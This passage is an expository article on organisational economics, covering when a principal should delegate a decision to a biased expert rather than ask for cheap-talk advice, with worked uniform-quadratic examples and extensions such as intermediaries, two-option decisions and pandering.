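# Asking a biased expert for advice or delegating the decision

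## The problem and the standard model

A standard problem in the economics of organisations is whether to ask a biased expert for advice or delegate the decision to him. It arises when one person has the right to decide, another has the relevant knowledge, and the two want somewhat different things.

Suppose a firm's head office must set a division's investment budget for the coming year. Only the division manager knows which projects are worth the money, but he likes running a large division, so he always wants a somewhat larger budget than is best for the firm. Economists call this taste for size empire building. *Allocation of Decision-making Authority* (Harris and Raviv, 2005) and *Optimal Design of Internal Capital Markets* (Malenko, 2011) both model investment decisions involving such a manager. The head office can ask the manager what the budget should be and then set it itself, but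 it must decide how far to trust his answer. Or it can let him set the budget, and the decision will then reflect both his full knowledge and his taste for size.

The head office is the *principal* ("she"), who initially has the right to decide. The manager is the *agent* ("he"), whose preferences differ from hers. The *state* is the fact that determines the best decision, in this case the budget that would serve the firm best. Only the agent knows the state. The *bias*, b, is the distance between the decision the agent wants and the one the principal would want if she knew the state.

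When the principal asks, she gets *cheap talk*, which is advice that is free to give, binds nobody and cannot be verified. The manager attaches no audited accounts to his answer and faces no penalty if it turns out to be inflated. Much real advice is not entirely free to give. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) studies an agent who can also send messages in which misreporting lowers his payoff, and finds that the model comes arbitrarily close to the pure cheap-talk model as that loss shrinks.

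Under *full delegation* the agent decides without restriction and the principal cannot reverse the decision. If she could reverse it, delegation could turn back into advice. For example, a manager who picks his own budget reveals what he knows, and a head office that knows his bias could then cut the budget to the figure it prefers. If he expects the cut, he will choose a different figure. Full delegation therefore requires *commitment*, the principal's ability to keep to a rule or a transfer of authority when she would later prefer to break it. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), from a game theory course at MIT, also uses commitment to distinguish delegation from cheap talk, in which the principal cannot bind herself to a way of responding to messages.

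If the principal delegates, she suffers a *loss of control* because the agent decides by his own preferences. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2000) used the phrase in this sense. If she asks for advice instead, she suffers a *loss of information* because a biased agent's advice is imprecise. Foerster and Habermacher credit Dessein with showing that a principal often delegates to avoid losing information, but may keep authority to avoid losing control when her objectives and the agent's differ considerably.

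### The uniform-quadratic model

Comparing the two losses requires a way to measure them, and most of the literature starts with the same small model. The state θ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the decision is a. The principal's loss is (a − θ)² and the agent's is (a − θ − b)², where b is zero or positive and known to both. So she wants a = θ, he wants a = θ + b, and for both of them, doubling the distance from the preferred decision quadruples the loss. In the budget case, 0 is the smallest budget anyone would consider and 1 is the largest, so b = 0.05 means that the manager always wants an extra twentieth of that range.

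These are strong simplifications. Harris and Raviv, for example, give the chief executive private information of her own, whereas here the principal knows only the range. But the loss functions are less arbitrary than they look. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) uses the same ones for the size of an investment, and assumes b is positive because of the evidence on empire building. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) derives them from the portfolio choice of an investor who consults a financial adviser, whose bias can come from commissions on the sums invested.

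The model gives two benchmarks. If the principal decides without any information, she sets a = 1/2, the middle of the range, and her expected loss is 1/12, the variance of the state. If she delegates fully, she gets a = θ + b in every state, so her loss is always b², which is the loss of control. The loss of information is harder to calculate.

### Why exact advice fails

If the principal believed every report, an agent with b = 0.05 who saw a state of 0.40 would report 0.45, and she would set the decision at 0.45, exactly what he wants. But she knows his preferences, so she would subtract 0.05 from his report. He would foresee that and report 0.50. She would then subtract 0.10, he would add another 0.05, and so on without end. Any rule that let her infer the state exactly from his report would give him a reason to send the report meant for a slightly higher state. Ottaviani gives the shortest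 version of this argument. If reports revealed the state, an agent who saw state 0 would get the decision 0 and lose b², but he could avoid that loss by sending the report meant for state b, which would get him the decision b.

The argument assumes that the principal sees through the agent. Ottaviani also considers the case where only a share p of principals do so and the rest follow recommendations to the letter. Exaggerating can then hurt the agent, because the literal-minded principals may go further than even he wants. In one equilibrium he reports θ + b/(1 − p), provided he can report values above the highest possible state. The sophisticated principals subtract the inflation and learn the state exactly, at the expense of the others. When every principal is sophisticated, this deterrent to exaggeration disappears.

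Exact advice can also survive if the agent cannot lie by a small amount. In one of Wolitzky's examples, the state is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 and the bias is 3/16. An agent who sees 0 wants a decision of 3/16. Telling the truth leaves the decision 3/16 too low, while claiming 1/4 makes it only 1/16 too high, so he lies. If the bias were below 1/8, the smallest available lie would miss his target by more than the truth does, and he would be honest. With enough states added in between, he would again have a reason to lie.

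### Why advice sorts states into intervals

When the state can take any value, coarse language can make even the smallest lie a large one, as the widely spaced states did in that example.

Suppose the agent can say only "low" or "high", and that the words at first divide the scale at 0.5. The principal responds to each word with the midpoint of its range, 0.25 or 0.75, because that minimises her expected loss. With b still at 0.05, an agent who sees 0.48 wants 0.53, which is nearer to 0.75 than to 0.25, so he says "high". Every agent who sees a state between 0.45 and 0.5 does the same, so "high" no longer means that the state is above 0.5, as she assumed. The dividing point has to move down until an agent who sees exactly that state is indifferent between the two words. This happens at 0.4, where the principal's responses are 0.2 and 0.7 and the agent wants 0.45, halfway between them. An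 agent who sees a state a little below 0.4 now prefers to say "low", because 0.2 is closer than 0.7 to the decision he wants.

The word "high" ends up covering 0.6 of the scale and "low" only 0.4. Alonso and Matouschek give the intuition in terms of projects: the agent always prefers larger ones than the principal does, so his proposals lose credibility as they grow. (An agent who wanted smaller decisions than the principal would face the reverse, and his vaguest messages would be the low ones.)

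The same condition fixes every longer list of messages. Let the intervals have boundaries x₀ = 0, x₁, and so on up to x_N = 1. At each inner boundary x_i the agent's preferred decision, x_i + b, must lie halfway between the midpoints of the two neighbouring intervals. Rearranging gives

x_{i+1} − x_i = (x_i − x_{i−1}) + 4b,

so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest has length ℓ, the lengths of all N add up to Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b, and this sum has to equal 1. Since ℓ must be positive, N intervals are possible only when

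2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With b = 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so at most three intervals are possible. Two intervals require b below 1/4, so no informative advice is possible when the bias is 1/4 or more. A single interval then covers the whole scale, and the principal sets 1/2 and loses 1/12, as without advice.

Her loss from advice comes from the width of the intervals. Within an interval of length ℓ her expected loss is ℓ²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability ℓ, so the interval contributes ℓ³/12. Summing over all N gives an expected loss of

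1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is her loss if the N intervals were equal. The second is the additional loss because the bias makes them unequal. Adding an interval lowers the first term and raises the second, and algebra shows that the total falls exactly when the additional interval fits. The next table evaluates the formula at several values of b, using the largest possible N for each.

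| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Length of the narrowest | Length of the widest | Principal's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023 | 0.263 | 0.0033 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133 | 0.533 | 0.0159 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.0308 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.0608 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0833 |

The bias of 0.01 in the top row has a surprisingly large effect. If budgets range from nothing to £10 million, this bias means that the manager wants £100,000 more than the firm would choose. That small disagreement makes his most favourable report as vague as something like "between £7.4 million and £10 million".

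The agent does not gain from this either. The principal correctly discounts his messages, so the decision equals the state on average and the agent gets none of the excess he wanted. Under Wolitzky's formulas, his expected loss is the principal's loss plus b². He would lose only b² if he could commit to telling the truth, but cheap talk gives him no way to commit.

### Which equilibrium to compare

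The condition on N sets an upper limit on the number of intervals, and an equilibrium also exists for every smaller number. The equilibrium with N = 1 always exists. In it, the agent's words carry no information and the principal ignores them, which game theorists call babbling. Comparing advice with delegation therefore requires specifying an equilibrium. The usual choice, also used from here on, is the most informative one, which has the largest N that the bias allows.

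There are decent reasons to focus on the equilibrium with the most intervals. Before the agent learns the state, both parties prefer more intervals to fewer, so one might expect them to settle on the maximum. Wolitzky also reports a more formal argument, by Chen, Kartik and Sobel in 2008. An agent with an upward bias ought to be credible when he confesses to the lowest state, so an equilibrium looks doubtful if an agent in state 0 would gain by confessing. With b = 0.05 again, the agent in state 0 wants a decision of 0.05. He gets 0.5 under babbling and 0.2 with two intervals, and would rather confess and get 0 in both cases. With three intervals he gets about 0.067, which he prefers to 0. In the uniform-quadratic model, only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes this test.

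The choice also favours advice. Any delegation that is preferred under this comparison is better than the best outcome cheap talk can achieve, and real conversations may achieve less.

### Where the two models came from

The interval result holds well beyond the example. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved for a broad class of preferences that the agent in effect reports only which interval of a partition the state lies in. Wolitzky sets out the conditions: both parties' preferences must be smooth and have a single peak, both must want higher decisions in higher states, and the agent's preferred decision must exceed the principal's by at least some fixed amount in every state. Any two decisions the agent can bring about then differ by more than that amount, so there are only finitely many of them. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in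 the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem stands. The formulas for interval lengths and losses, however, apply only to the uniform-quadratic case.

Thomas Schelling observed in 1960 that talk matters a great deal between parties with common interests and very little between opponents. According to Wolitzky, this led Crawford and Sobel to study the cases in between. In their model, the principal cannot commit in advance to how she will respond, so she hears the message and then does what is best for her.

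In work of 1977 and 1984, Bengt Holmström assumed instead that the principal can commit. Her problem is to choose the set of decisions from which the agent may pick, and Alonso and Matouschek's *Optimal Delegation* (2008) later characterised the solution. Holmström pointed out that delegating in this way amounts to asking the agent for information and promising to act on it by a fixed rule. His model differs from Crawford and Sobel's only in that promise. The three knew each other's work early on, since Holmström's discussion paper *On The Theory of Delegation* and Crawford and Sobel's article cite each other. The direct comparison between full delegation and cheap talk came some two decades later, when Dessein asked which leaves the principal better off.

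## Why delegation beats advice when the bias is small

Dessein found that the principal does better by delegating than by asking for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty about the state. The result is stronger in the uniform-quadratic model, where a short proof shows that full delegation is better whenever the bias is small enough for advice to be informative.

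### The proof in the uniform case

Full delegation costs the principal b². Advice in N intervals costs her 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. Advice is informative only if N is at least 2, and N² − 1 is then at least 3, so the second term alone is at least b². Any informative advice therefore costs her at least

b² + 1/(12N²),

which is more than b². The unevenness of the intervals alone costs her at least as much as letting the agent have his way, and she bears the loss from their average width as well.

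The inequality holds for every informative equilibrium, not just the most informative one. When b lies between 1/12 and 1/4, the agent can convey at most two intervals. The unevenness of the intervals then adds b² to the expected loss, and delegation is better by exactly 1/48, or about 0.021.

Once b reaches 1/4, advice conveys no information, so the alternative to delegation is an uninformed decision, which has an expected loss of 1/12. Delegation has a loss of b², so it remains better until b reaches 1/√12, or about 0.289. As Ottaviani points out, for biases between 0.25 and 0.289 the principal learns nothing from the agent's advice but should still let him decide. His decision is too high in every state, but it is better than an uninformed one because it varies with the state.

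| Bias b | Loss from advice | Loss from full delegation | Advice loss as a multiple of delegation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 33 |
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 6.4 |
| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 3.1 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 1.5 |
| 0.27 | 0.0833 | 0.0729 | 1.1 |
| 0.35 | 0.0833 | 0.1225 | 0.7 |

The agent also gains from delegation, since he gets his preferred decision in every state. The principal gains only on average. When b = 0.1, advice leads her to choose either 0.15 or 0.65. In 40 per cent of states, her choice is closer to the truth than the agent's would be. In the other states, her choice can miss by as much as 0.35, while the agent's would always miss by 0.1.

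### Why the gap widens as the bias shrinks

As the two parties' preferences converge, advice improves because the agent has less reason to mislead. But the table shows that delegation improves much faster.

Advice does worse because its distortions accumulate. Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it, so N intervals fit on the scale only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1. For a small bias, the largest possible N is about 1/√(2b), so the bias has to fall to a quarter of its size before the agent can use twice as many intervals. Putting N² ≈ 1/(2b) into the formula for the loss makes each of its two terms about b/6, so the loss from advice is about b/3.

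The loss from delegation is b². Halving the bias thus halves the loss from advice but divides the loss from delegation by four. (Ottaviani's preliminary draft has the loss from advice shrinking only with √b, but this comes from a misprint, 1/(12N) where the formula should have 1/(12N²).)

The manager in the earlier example wants £100,000 more than the firm would choose, and budgets range from nothing to £10 million. If he sets the budget, it is £100,000 too high every year. If he advises and head office sets it, the budget is right on average, but the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is about £575,000.

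Delegation still beats advice when the bias is small, even if the agent reports through a neutral mediator. The mediator has no stake in the decision and deliberately blurs the agent's messages, which makes exaggeration less rewarding and lets the agent reveal more. Liang's *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* cites a 2009 result by Maria Goltsman and colleagues that the best such mediator reduces the principal's loss to b(1 − b)/3. At b = 0.2, the loss is 0.053, compared with 0.061 without a mediator. For small b the loss is still about b/3, and it exceeds b², the loss from delegation, whenever b is below 1/4.

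### Uncertainty and risk aversion

Dessein's condition depends on the ratio of the bias to the principal's uncertainty. If the state can lie anywhere in a range of width w, every result above holds with b/w in place of b. Suppose a manager wants £300,000 more than is best for the firm. If the right budget could be anywhere between £5 million and £15 million, the relative bias is 0.03 and head office should let him decide. If it must be between £9.5 million and £10.5 million, the relative bias is 0.3 and head office does better to set the budget at £10 million without asking him.

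With squared losses, delegation beats an uninformed decision exactly when the bias b is smaller than the state's standard deviation, for any distribution of the state. The principal's expected loss is the variance of the state if she decides without information and b² if she delegates.

More variance helps delegation only if the disagreement does not grow with it. Deimen and Szalay (2024), in *Communication in the Shadow of Catastrophe*, study a case where the disagreement does grow. Their expert wants the decision to match the state θ. The decision-maker wants this too, but her loss also includes γ times the square of any departure from the existing plan, which would be the right decision in an average state. If θ and the decision are both measured from that plan, her loss is γθ² under the expert's choice and θ² if she keeps the plan. Both losses are on average proportional to the variance,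 so stretching the distribution does not change which is smaller. Deimen and Szalay prove that stretching does not change the ranking of delegation and advice either.

The ranking of delegation and advice does depend on the shape of the distribution. If extreme states become more likely while the variance stays the same, advice does worse relative to delegation, because a decision-maker who bears the cost of changing course responds too weakly to the states that call for the largest changes. The paper illustrates this with the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, though without claiming that its model fits the case closely. BP had budgeted time and money for a standard procedure and kept to it against expert advice. For example, it used 6 centralisers (devices that keep the pipe centred in the well) instead of 16.

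The principal's risk aversion, which Dessein lists among the things that determine the benefit of delegation, also works in its favour. In the uniform case one can see why by looking at the average size of her errors instead of their squares. Within an interval of length ℓ, the state is on average ℓ/4 away from the midpoint. Averaging over all N intervals gives

1/(4N) + b²N(N² − 1)/3.

The sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so this average is at least b√((N² − 1)/3), which is at least b when N is 2 or more. Informative advice therefore produces errors that are on average no smaller than the agent's bias and that vary from state to state, whereas delegation always produces an error of exactly b. Any principal whose loss rises more than proportionately with the size of the error will prefer the constant error, so the result does not depend on the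 standard model's use of squared loss.

The more averse the decision maker is to large errors, the more bias she should also tolerate in the expert before she decides on her own. The limit is 0.25 if her loss is proportional to the error, 0.289 if it is proportional to the square of the error, and 0.334 if it is proportional to the fourth power.

### Beyond the uniform case

Dessein's general theorem covers many distributions of the state besides the uniform, and any losses that are symmetric and convex, meaning that errors in either direction count equally and each additional unit of error adds at least as much loss as the last. According to Ottaviani, the theorem shows that delegation is better if the bias is small enough, and how small depends on the distribution. Only the uniform case supports the stronger claim that delegation is better whenever advice could be informative. Later papers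 often cite this stronger claim as Dessein's result, but it is false as a general rule. Chen and Gordon (2015) give conditions under which informative advice beats delegation when the state follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on a bounded scale.

Delegation still beats advice when the distribution is not uniform, provided the bias b is small enough. As the bias shrinks, so do the intervals, and any smooth distribution is nearly flat over a short enough interval. The conditions that fix the boundaries then resemble those of the uniform case. A sloping distribution makes the intervals grow faster in some places and more slowly in others, but as long as no part of a bounded scale is extremely unlikely, their lengths still shrink only in proportion to √b. The loss from advice therefore stays proportional to b, with a multiple other than 1/3, while the loss from delegation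 is b² whatever the distribution. *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest* (Dilmé, 2022) works out the approximation for Crawford and Sobel's general model and shows how precisely the agent communicates each state, depending on the distribution and on how the bias varies between states.

A principal who is confident that the bias is very small can use the result without knowing much about the distribution, but if the bias is moderate, she needs to know the distribution's shape.

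### What each premise contributes

The argument assumes that the agent knows the state exactly, so his decision misses the principal's target by exactly b. If he has only an estimate, the variance it leaves unexplained adds the same amount to her loss whether he decides, advises or stays out of it, so it cancels when she compares these options. But he then has less knowledge to contribute, so she should accept less bias. If his estimate accounts for half of the variance in the state, delegation beats an uninformed decision only up to a bias of 0.204, down from 0.289.

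It also assumes that the principal has no information of her own. If she knew something the agent did not, delegation would leave that information unused. Even knowledge that they share weakens the case for delegation. If both know which half of the scale the state lies in, her uncertainty covers only half the range, and the greatest bias at which she should delegate rather than decide alone also halves, to 0.144.

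The bias is known and constant. If the principal were unsure of it, the agent's reports would be harder to interpret and his decisions harder to predict, so the values of advice and delegation would both change. Because the bias is constant, the principal loses b² by delegating, whatever the state. In Deimen and Szalay's model, disagreement is greatest in extreme states, yet heavier tails favour delegation. They call this surprising, since one might expect the principal to want control in those states.

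Because the decision can take any value on a continuous scale, an agent with authority can adjust it to every small difference between states, and coarse advice cannot convey those differences. If the principal could only accept or reject a project, the agent could convey his preferred choice in a single word, and advice could lead to the same decision as delegation.

Finally, the transfer of authority is irrevocable. If the principal could overrule the expert, delegation would turn back into cheap talk. Ottaviani describes the principal as someone who would gain by committing to be naive and follow every recommendation exactly. She knows that each recommendation is too high by b, but the expert makes it precise only because she will not correct it. According to Dessein, even keeping a veto typically leaves her worse off than full delegation unless the conflict is extreme.

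### Delegating to an intermediary

When the bias is larger, giving the agent full control hurts the principal more. Dessein identified cases in which the principal does best to delegate the decision to an intermediary whose preferences lie between hers and the agent's. The intermediary does not know the state, so he asks the agent for advice and then decides. Dessein describes this as a way to limit the loss of control while keeping enough communication.

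In the uniform-quadratic case, suppose the intermediary has a bias m between 0 and b. The agent's bias relative to him is only b − m, so the agent can reveal more to him than to the principal. The intermediary learns which interval contains the state and chooses its midpoint plus m. The principal's loss is m² from the intermediary's bias, plus the loss from advice at a bias of b − m. When m = 0, this is the same as keeping the decision and asking for advice. The agent has no reason to mislead the intermediary when m = b, so the result is the same as full delegation to the agent.

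Suppose b = 0.3. The agent's advice would be worthless to the principal, full delegation would cost her 0.09, and deciding on her own would cost 0.083. Now she appoints an intermediary with a bias of 0.15, for example a regional director who likes large divisions half as much as the division manager does. The agent can credibly tell him whether the state is below or above 0.2, and he responds with 0.25 or 0.75. Her loss is 0.0225 for his bias and 0.0433 for the coarseness of what he hears, 0.066 in total. She gets some use out of information that neither of the two simpler arrangements could give her at an acceptable price. (A cap on what the agent may choose would do better still, at 0.054.)

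When the agent's bias b is below 1/6, the principal should delegate to the agent directly rather than use an intermediary. Replacing the agent with someone less biased by a small amount d reduces the loss of control by b² − (b − d)², or about 2bd, but it also adds an information loss of about d/3. The intermediary therefore helps only if 2b is greater than 1/3, that is, if b is above 1/6. For biases between 1/6 and about 0.354, the best intermediary beats full delegation, direct advice and an uninformed decision.

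The principal benefits from appointing an intermediary only if he has to make the decision himself. He faces the same choice she did, and Dessein's result applies to him too. In the example, he loses 0.043 if he acts on the agent's advice but only 0.0225 if he lets the agent decide. He would therefore prefer to let the agent decide, and the principal would again lose 0.09.

She may also be tempted to overrule him, as she would be with the agent. *Waiting for Fake News* (2023) addresses this problem in a different model, where the choice is between a safe and a risky option and the informed party can fake evidence. Under certain conditions, the principal gains by delegating to an intermediary who values the safe option slightly less than she does. Whenever he chooses the risky option, she would choose it too, so she never wants to overrule him, though she would sometimes want to overrule the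 agent. In that setting, an intermediary reduces her need to commit to the delegation, whereas the uniform-quadratic model assumes that she can commit.

### When the principal cannot reach the informed party

So far the principal could choose whether to use an intermediary, but in many hierarchies she has to go through one. Liang models a minister, a senior official and a junior official. Only the junior official knows the state, and the minister cannot talk to him or delegate to him directly. She can give the senior official a range of permitted decisions, and he can then consult the junior official or let him choose from part of that range. Or she can make the decision herself after hearing what the senior official passes on.

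If the senior official's bias lies between the minister's and the junior's, the chain does no harm. The senior wants to give the junior more freedom than the minister would, so the minister caps the senior's range at the level she would have set for the junior, and the senior passes that range on. If the minister can choose who gets which post, the less biased official should usually be the junior, because the junior has the information. If one official has a bias of 0.1, a more biased colleague should be the junior only if his bias exceeds about 0.33.

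Advice can beat delegation if the senior's bias is opposite to the junior's. In Liang's example the junior has a bias of 1/3 and the senior a bias of −1/9, so the senior wants smaller decisions than the minister does. If she delegates, he caps the junior's decision at 4/9, and her loss is 0.082, barely below the 0.083 from deciding without any information. If she keeps the decision, the senior's opposite bias gives him a reason to blur the junior's reports, much as the neutral mediator would. Liang cites a proof by Maxim Ivanov that a go-between with a suitable opposite bias can achieve the same loss as the mediator, b(1 − b)/3, which here is 2/27, or 0.074.

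Liang presents this as a reversal of Dessein's conclusion. The reversal holds for this chain of command, but it does not apply when the bias is small and contact is direct. A junior with a bias of 1/3 could tell the minister nothing credible face to face, and full delegation to him would give her a loss of 0.111, more than if she decided alone. The reversal also requires the senior's opposing bias to be large enough. If it were closer to zero than −0.089, delegation through him would beat even the best mediated advice. If the minister could reach the junior directly, she could impose the cap herself and lose only 0.062, less than under any arrangement involving this senior.

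## Where the small-bias result fails

Delegation is better when the bias is small because an agent with authority can act on details that his advice could not credibly convey. This advantage shrinks if the principal has her own knowledge, since delegation may leave it unused. It can also disappear if the agent's advice is more precise than in the standard model.

### When the principal has information too

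In Harris and Raviv's model, the chief executive and the division manager both have private information about the best investment. Suppose the best budget is the sum of a local part, which only the manager knows, and a company-wide part, which only the chief executive knows. If she keeps the decision, he reports on the local part and she adds what she knows. If she delegates, she briefs him on the company-wide part and he decides. Her briefing is also cheap talk. She expects him to overspend by b, so she has a reason to understate the company-wide part, and her messages become coarse, as his do.

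Her loss from delegating is therefore b² plus the loss from her own coarse briefing. When the bias is small, coarse talk about a quantity with a range of width w causes a loss of about wb/3. Her loss is then b/3 times the width of the part he knows if she keeps the decision, and b/3 times the width of the part she knows, plus b², if she delegates. For a very small bias, b² hardly matters, so the decision should go to whoever has the more important information. If that is the principal, asking for advice is better than delegating, however small the bias. Harris and Raviv likewise find that delegation becomes more likely as the manager's information becomes more important, and less likely as the chief executive's does.

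They also find that a larger bias can make delegation more attractive. This happens in the budget example if the manager's part varies over a range of width 1 and the chief executive's over a range of width 0.8.

| Bias b | Her loss if she keeps the decision | Her loss if she delegates | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0151 | Delegate |
| 0.07 | 0.0223 | 0.0231 | Keep |
| 0.083 | 0.0276 | 0.0271 | Delegate |
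| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0333 | Keep |

At biases of 0.07 and 0.083, the manager's advice has three intervals and the chief executive's briefing has only two. If she keeps the decision, the unevenness of his three intervals adds 8b²/3 to her expected loss. If she delegates, the unevenness of her two intervals adds b² and the loss of control adds another b², for a total of 2b². A larger bias therefore raises her loss more when she relies on his advice than when she delegates. Harris and Raviv likewise explain that a larger bias makes the manager's decision worse, but can also reduce communication more when she keeps the decision than when she delegates it. In Dessein's model the principal has nothing to communicate, so a larger bias never favours delegation.

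The differences in the table are at most 8 per cent, so a principal who chose wrongly would lose little. The reversal matters more to someone trying to infer a manager's bias from how much authority he has. The size of approved investments can also mislead. Harris and Raviv show that if the bias is not too large, investments approved at a higher level are on average larger than those approved lower down, even though the manager prefers large investments. Within one firm and one type of project, the opposite holds.

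A principal with her own information can also wait to see it before deciding whether to delegate. Harris and Raviv identify situations in which she would rather commit in advance to who will make the decision. Kellogg Insight's *Shareholders vs. Management* reports a related result from their work on corporate control: shareholders with private information sometimes fail to delegate when doing so would raise the value of their shares.

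### When the agent knows only part of what matters

Agastya, Bag and Chakraborty (2014), in *Communication and authority with a partially informed expert*, study an expert who knows only some of the relevant factors. They show that what he does not know can change the ranking of advice and delegation, although it does not in the uniform-quadratic model. This uncertainty can make his advice worse or better, and can even lead him to reveal everything he knows. The effect depends on a statistic they call the effective bias.

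Uncertainty can change how much the expert and the decision-maker disagree. For example, a manager knows the demand for a new plant but not its construction cost, which could move the best budget up or down by as much as 0.1. If the cost were known, he would want a budget 0.05 larger than head office would. Head office minds overspending and underspending equally, so it would aim for the middle of the range. The manager would have to answer for an overrun, so he minds each pound of overspending three times as much as a pound of underspending. If all costs in the range are equally likely, he lowers his preferred budget by 0.05 as a safety margin, which exactly offsets his preference for a larger budget. He then wants the same budget as head office and can tell it the truth about demand, so delegation no longer has an advantage.

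If head office is the cautious one instead, its margin adds to the disagreement. With a bias of 0.01, the budgets the two would choose on the manager's information then differ by 0.06. A principal who judged the conflict by what each would want with full information would badly underestimate it.

Agastya and colleagues find that one cannot say in general whether the principal prefers delegation, however close the two parties' preferences are. They find this even with squared losses, where the riskiness of the unknown factors does not affect how much the agent reveals. Dessein's theorem requires an agent who knows everything relevant, or whose ignorance leaves the disagreement unchanged.

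### Accept or reject

Many decisions have only two options. A bank's loan officer, for instance, typically earns a reward when a mortgage goes through, and the underwriting department accepts or rejects the application. In *Accept or Reject?*, Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014) find that for such decisions, informative advice to an uninformed principal leads to the same outcome as delegation.

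Suppose a good project earns the firm £1 million, a bad one loses it £1 million, and only a third of projects are good. Without advice, head office rejects them all and earns nothing. The division manager sees each project's score s, between 0 and 1. Scores have density 2s among good projects and 2(1 − s) among bad ones, so good projects tend to score higher. A project with score s is good with probability s/(2 − s), so head office would accept projects scoring above 2/3 if it could see the scores. The manager is biased because he gains an extra £1 million from a good project, so he wants to accept any project scoring above 1/2.

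If the expert decides, he accepts three quarters of the good projects and one quarter of the bad ones, and the firm earns £83,000 per proposal on average. If he only advises, he recommends acceptance at the same scores. Head office knows that he is too generous, but it follows his recommendation every time because 60 per cent of the projects he recommends are good, and only one in seven of the others is. The firm again earns £83,000. It would have earned £111,000 if head office had seen the scores itself.

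With only two options, the principal cannot correct for the bias by choosing something slightly lower than the agent recommends. She can only follow the recommendation or ignore it. As long as she does better by following it, the agent gets the option he prefers and has no reason to exaggerate further. The decision is therefore biased in his favour under advice as well as under delegation, while in the uniform-quadratic model advice does not produce this bias.

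The equivalence ends when the manager's extra gain exceeds £3 million. At £4 million he would accept any score above 2/7, and following his recommendations would lose the firm an average of £34,000 per proposal. Head office therefore ignores him and earns nothing, which is better than delegating. In Garfagnini and colleagues' model, delegation is a bad idea whenever advice is uninformative, because delegating means acting on the recommendations that the principal would rather ignore. They describe this result as fully general, but it fails in the uniform-quadratic model for biases between 0.25 and 0.289, where delegating is better even though advice is uninformative.

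If head office would accept every project if it received no advice, the manager's advice is informative whatever his bias. He advises rejection only when the evidence is bad enough to outweigh his enthusiasm for the project, so head office can believe him.

Asking for advice becomes better than delegating once the principal has a score of her own. Suppose head office sees a second score, independent of the manager's and just as reliable. It earns £111,000 if it ignores the manager and £83,000 if it delegates every decision to him. It earns £145,000 if it asks for his advice, rejecting outright when its own score is below 0.54, accepting outright when it is above 0.93, and following his recommendation in between. The manager knows that his recommendation matters only in this middle range, where head office's score is on balance encouraging, so he recommends acceptance whenever his own score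 is above 0.27.

Head office could get the same £145,000 by delegating only when its own score falls in that middle range. The manager would infer from being put in charge that the score was inconclusive, and would act as he does when he advises. But if the manager can also send a third message, a lukewarm recommendation that head office follows only when its own score is high, head office earns £147,000. Garfagnini and colleagues prove that advice with more than two messages beats this selective delegation. Such advice also beats a rule that requires both parties to vote for the project, which would earn £139,000 in the example.

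However, Garfagnini and colleagues cite a result that, in the uniform-quadratic model, the agent reveals less as the principal's own signal about the same fact becomes more precise. One reason is that the principal gives his report less weight, so he has to exaggerate more to move her decision by a given amount.

### Choosing among projects

When the agent must choose among several projects, he may agree with the principal about which is best and still mislead her. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, consider an agent who values every project exactly as the principal does but gets nothing if she takes her outside option, such as leaving the money unspent. He therefore has to recommend a project she will accept. If some projects look better than others when recommended, he may pander by recommending one of those even though he knows another is better for both of them.

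In their example, project 1 is worth either 1 or 7 and project 2 either 4 or 6, with all four combinations equally likely. If the agent always recommends the better project, recommending project 1 shows that it is worth 7. Recommending project 2 shows only that project 1 is worth 1, so project 2 is still worth 5 on average. Project 1 therefore looks better when recommended, although its average value beforehand is only 4, against 5 for project 2.

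If the outside option is worth 5 or less, the principal accepts either recommendation, and the agent has no reason to mislead her. If it is worth 5.2, she would refuse project 2 after an honest recommendation. To get project 2 accepted, the agent has to recommend it less often when it is worth only 4. In equilibrium, when project 1 is worth 1 and project 2 is worth 4, he recommends project 1 a third of the time. This raises the average value of project 2, when he recommends it, to 5.2. The principal always accepts project 1 but accepts project 2 only a quarter of the time, so when the projects are worth 1 and 4, the agent is indifferent between a certain 1 and a one-in-four chance of 4.

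She gets 5.75 on average from this advice. Delegation would give her 6, because an agent who does not need her approval always picks the better project. When the outside option is worth more than 5.5, pandering cannot make the advice persuasive, so she always takes the outside option. Delegation remains better until the outside option is worth 6.

Oddly, a better outside option can harm her. As its value rises from 5 to 5.5, her expected payoff from advice falls from 6 to 5.5, because the agent panders more. She would do better still if she could commit to accepting project 2 a quarter of the time whatever she inferred from the recommendation. The agent could then recommend the better project every time, and with an outside option of 5.2 she would get about 6.08. (The article puts her payoff from this rule at 6.6, but that is correct only when the outside option is itself worth 6.6.)

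Che and colleagues prove, under a condition on how the projects' values are distributed, that delegation is at least as good as advice whenever the agent can get either project accepted, and strictly better when he panders. They note that this result is stronger than Dessein's general theorem. Delegation fails in this setting only when the outside option is so valuable that the principal should not choose either project.

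### When disagreement about projects offsets pandering

Che and colleagues assume that the two parties rank the projects the same way. Chiba and Leong (2023), in *Countervailing Conflicts of Interest in Delegation Games*, also let them disagree about the ranking. For example, a city government asks an outside adviser whether to build a bridge or a pool. Only one of the projects would succeed, and each is equally likely to. The adviser wants a successful project for the sake of his reputation and bears none of the cost. The government and the adviser both learn the cost before the decision.

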